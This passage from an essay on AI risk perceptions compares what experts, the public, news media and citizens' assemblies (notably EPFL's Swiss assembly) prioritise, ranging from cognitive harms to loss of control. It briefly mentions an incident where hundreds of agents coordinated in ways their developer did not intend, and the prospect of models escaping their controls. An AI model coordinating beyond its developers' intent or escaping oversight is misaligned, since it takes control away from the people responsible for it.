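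In *The real long-term dangers of AI*, Bailey and Schneider want both sides to stop fighting about Terminator-style scenarios and concentrate on harm to the mind, including the loss of people's freedom to think. In lectures in Lisbon in 2024, Schneider described one way people could lose control of AI, in which AI services from different companies could organise themselves into "megasystems" that nobody designed and that ordinary methods of controlling a single model would miss.

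One company's chatbot might write an article, another's app might summarise it, and a third's assistant might help readers draft replies. If all three systems then learned from those replies, they could gradually narrow the range of opinions people encounter, without any company planning it. In an interview with Markowitz, Schneider warned that thought could become more uniform and argued that the debate about a single rogue system focuses on the wrong problem.

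The Hugging Face breach gives her idea a little support, because hundreds of agents coordinated in ways their developer hadn't intended. But they were all in one company's tests, which is very different from a system that spans the whole economy. Nobody has yet shown that such a megasystem exists or that it makes people think alike.

Dangers to people's minds can also look small because of how researchers measure them. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the Delphi panel's top concerns but only 20th of the 24 risks for severity. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, damage to democracy and loss of privacy, but not the loss of mental abilities. The low rank may therefore be due more to what the scale left out than to how serious the danger is. The students, parents and teachers in the Brookings study put this danger first.

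Other missing questions concern what people hope for. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 about the stories people tell about AI. The scholars thought most stories presented AI as either a threat, often a killer robot, or a miracle cure. They wanted more stories about everyday life and about what different people would want from the technology. One scholar with very poor eyesight longed for self-driving cars, while the scholar's partner hated the idea.

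Another asked who belongs to the "we" in "What do we want from AI?" Companies that develop self-driving cars want them, but people who will have to live with the cars may have had no say. This is also a long-term question, because early decisions about whose wishes AI should serve may be hard to change once cities depend on it.

Chubb and colleagues conclude that the dominant stories about AI distract and mislead the public. But they interviewed scholars, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, and didn't measure what the public believed. The scholars complained about missing questions, but almost all of them thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, and one called the idea that AI could substitute for humans "absolute nonsense". Many specialists now take the question of superintelligence seriously.

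### What people ask after time to learn

Most people who answer a poll have had only a few seconds to think. In a citizens' assembly or jury, organisers choose a small group that broadly resembles the population and give its members time to hear from speakers and discuss a subject. If long-term dangers get little attention only because they are unfamiliar, they should get more in these groups.

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly of 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland who met for four days in November 2025. The centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva. It wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 734 completed a questionnaire and 177 were willing and available to take part. A weighted lottery then produced a group with a mix of ages, education levels and political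 views.

In the questionnaire, completed before the assembly began, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59 per cent were as concerned about job losses. Respondents could also choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, and 68 per cent chose privacy. The published figures imply that about 40 per cent chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI and about 17 per cent chose preventing unemployment and supporting workers.

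After their discussions, the 40 participants settled on five issues: the role of the state, access and education, work, how to tell human creations from AI output, and responsible use. None was mainly about uncontrollable AI. The participants came closest in a general message at the start of their report, where they called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on its power to make decisions by itself.

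The participants gave more attention to slower social harms. They wanted help for people who become dependent on AI, and more money for sports clubs, theatres and other places where people meet. They also proposed a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses.

The change may partly reflect the different purposes of the questionnaire and the assembly. People can worry about a superintelligence in California without knowing what a Swiss canton should do about it. A group that has to produce practical proposals for its own country will naturally turn to schools, labels and unemployment insurance.

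The information participants received may matter too. They chose the five issues, but the organisers chose the speakers. A professor from the EPFL AI Center explained how AI works, what resources it needs and what Swiss projects were doing. Two members of parliament discussed data security, regulation and the country's control over its own technology. The published programme lists no session on how people might lose control of advanced AI.

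By the end, participants viewed AI more favourably on average, and they rated the organisers highly for neutrality. In one proposal, they called for lasting funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example recipient. This doesn't show that anyone steered them, but a centre that works on AI is not the ideal organisation to brief citizens on whether AI development should slow down.

Organisers of other forums chose narrower subjects. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that a jury of 24 people made 25 recommendations about AI in Irish healthcare and insisted that AI should always work alongside humans. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on software that makes decisions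 about people. That law doesn't deal with generative AI. Neither group had much reason to discuss extinction, so we can't infer from their silence how much it worried them.

AI companies have helped to organise some of these discussions. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes a forum on chatbots that the university ran with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team. According to Stanford FSI, the university ran another forum in 2026, on AI agents, which DoorDash and Microsoft joined. Companies can use these events to learn how people want their products to behave, but they have less reason to ask whether anyone should build more powerful ones.

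Learning about AI can shift people's opinions in different directions. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes a controlled experiment in which people became more supportive of using AI in decisions after learning about specific uses. But at the Harvard event where Soares spoke, Kestin and Soares found that the share of the audience who strongly agreed that preventing extinction should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent. That audience was self-selected, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that what people are told matters at least as much as how long they have to think.

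None of these forums ran a fair test, which would randomly divide one group of citizens between two assemblies and give both the same open question. Both would hear a general introduction to AI, but only one would also hear from researchers who fear losing control of it and from others who doubt the danger. If only that assembly chose loss of control as a priority, the extra briefing would be the most likely reason.

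Ireland may soon have a chance to hold a citizens' assembly on AI. Its parliamentary committee on AI called for one in December 2025, along with a national register of AI risks, RTÉ reported. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the committee repeated the call for an assembly the following June. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that a one-day meeting of 99 participants in Scotland led to a similar recommendation. The concerns an assembly raises would depend heavily on the question it is given. It will probably discuss hospitals and schools if asked how public services should use AI, but might produce a very different list if asked what irreversible effects AI could have by 2050.

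### Whose questions should set the standard

The main sources address different questions, so the percentages below can't be compared between rows. An expert could choose only three of 24 risks, while a Swiss respondent could say they were very concerned about every risk. The news figures measure how often journalists mentioned a danger, and the teachers discussed only children's education.

| Group | Source and measure | Most prominent concerns | Loss of control or extinction |
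|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*: top three concerns for 2025–2030 | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%) | Dangerous capabilities (21.6%), a category that also includes misuse |
| Swiss public | EPFL AI Center: very or extremely concerned | Malicious uses (81%), deepfakes and disinformation (77%), privacy (65%) | AI too powerful or uncontrollable (63%) |
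| American public | ABC News poll: high risk | Hacking (73%), job losses (65%), inability to decide without AI (62%) | Extinction (33%) |
| News media | Allaham and colleagues: share of articles on AI's negative effects | Societal harms (50.6%), legal and rights-related harms (32.9%), cognitive harms (14.2%) | Existential risk (7.2%) |
| Teachers | Brookings: main risk to children | Weaker thinking (44%) | Not among the six groups of risks |

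Experts in the Delphi study and the public in both surveys rank deliberate misuse of AI first, although the experts' category also includes weapons. The clearest mismatch is power centralisation, which ranks second among experts and appears nowhere else in the table. But the Swiss questionnaire didn't ask people to rate it, and the nearest item in the ABC poll was economic inequality, so the mismatch may reflect the survey questions rather than a lack of public concern.

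Even where the lists differ, the public isn't necessarily wrong, because experts disagree too widely to provide a single standard. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Kestin and Soares used for comparison, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent because some researchers gave much higher figures.

The people most exposed to AI's dangers also have a claim to say which ones matter. The Delphi panel judged users and the wider public most vulnerable to most risks, and developers and governments most responsible for preventing them. Developers may have financial reasons to prefer some questions to others, as the dispute over copyrighted training data suggests.

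Many of the disagreements are also about values. An expert may know more than a voter about whether a model could escape its controls, but that knowledge can't settle how much risk of extinction is acceptable in return for faster cancer cures. The Delphi researchers similarly think better data would not resolve most of the disagreement about responsibility.

The public may overrate a danger because it appears in films, or never consider one because no pollster has mentioned it. Specialists with relevant evidence are usually a better guide to how likely something is, provided they explain how uncertain they are. A researcher might be able to estimate how many pupils would become dependent on an AI tutor, but parents, teachers and pupils should have a say in how much dependence they would accept in return for better grades.
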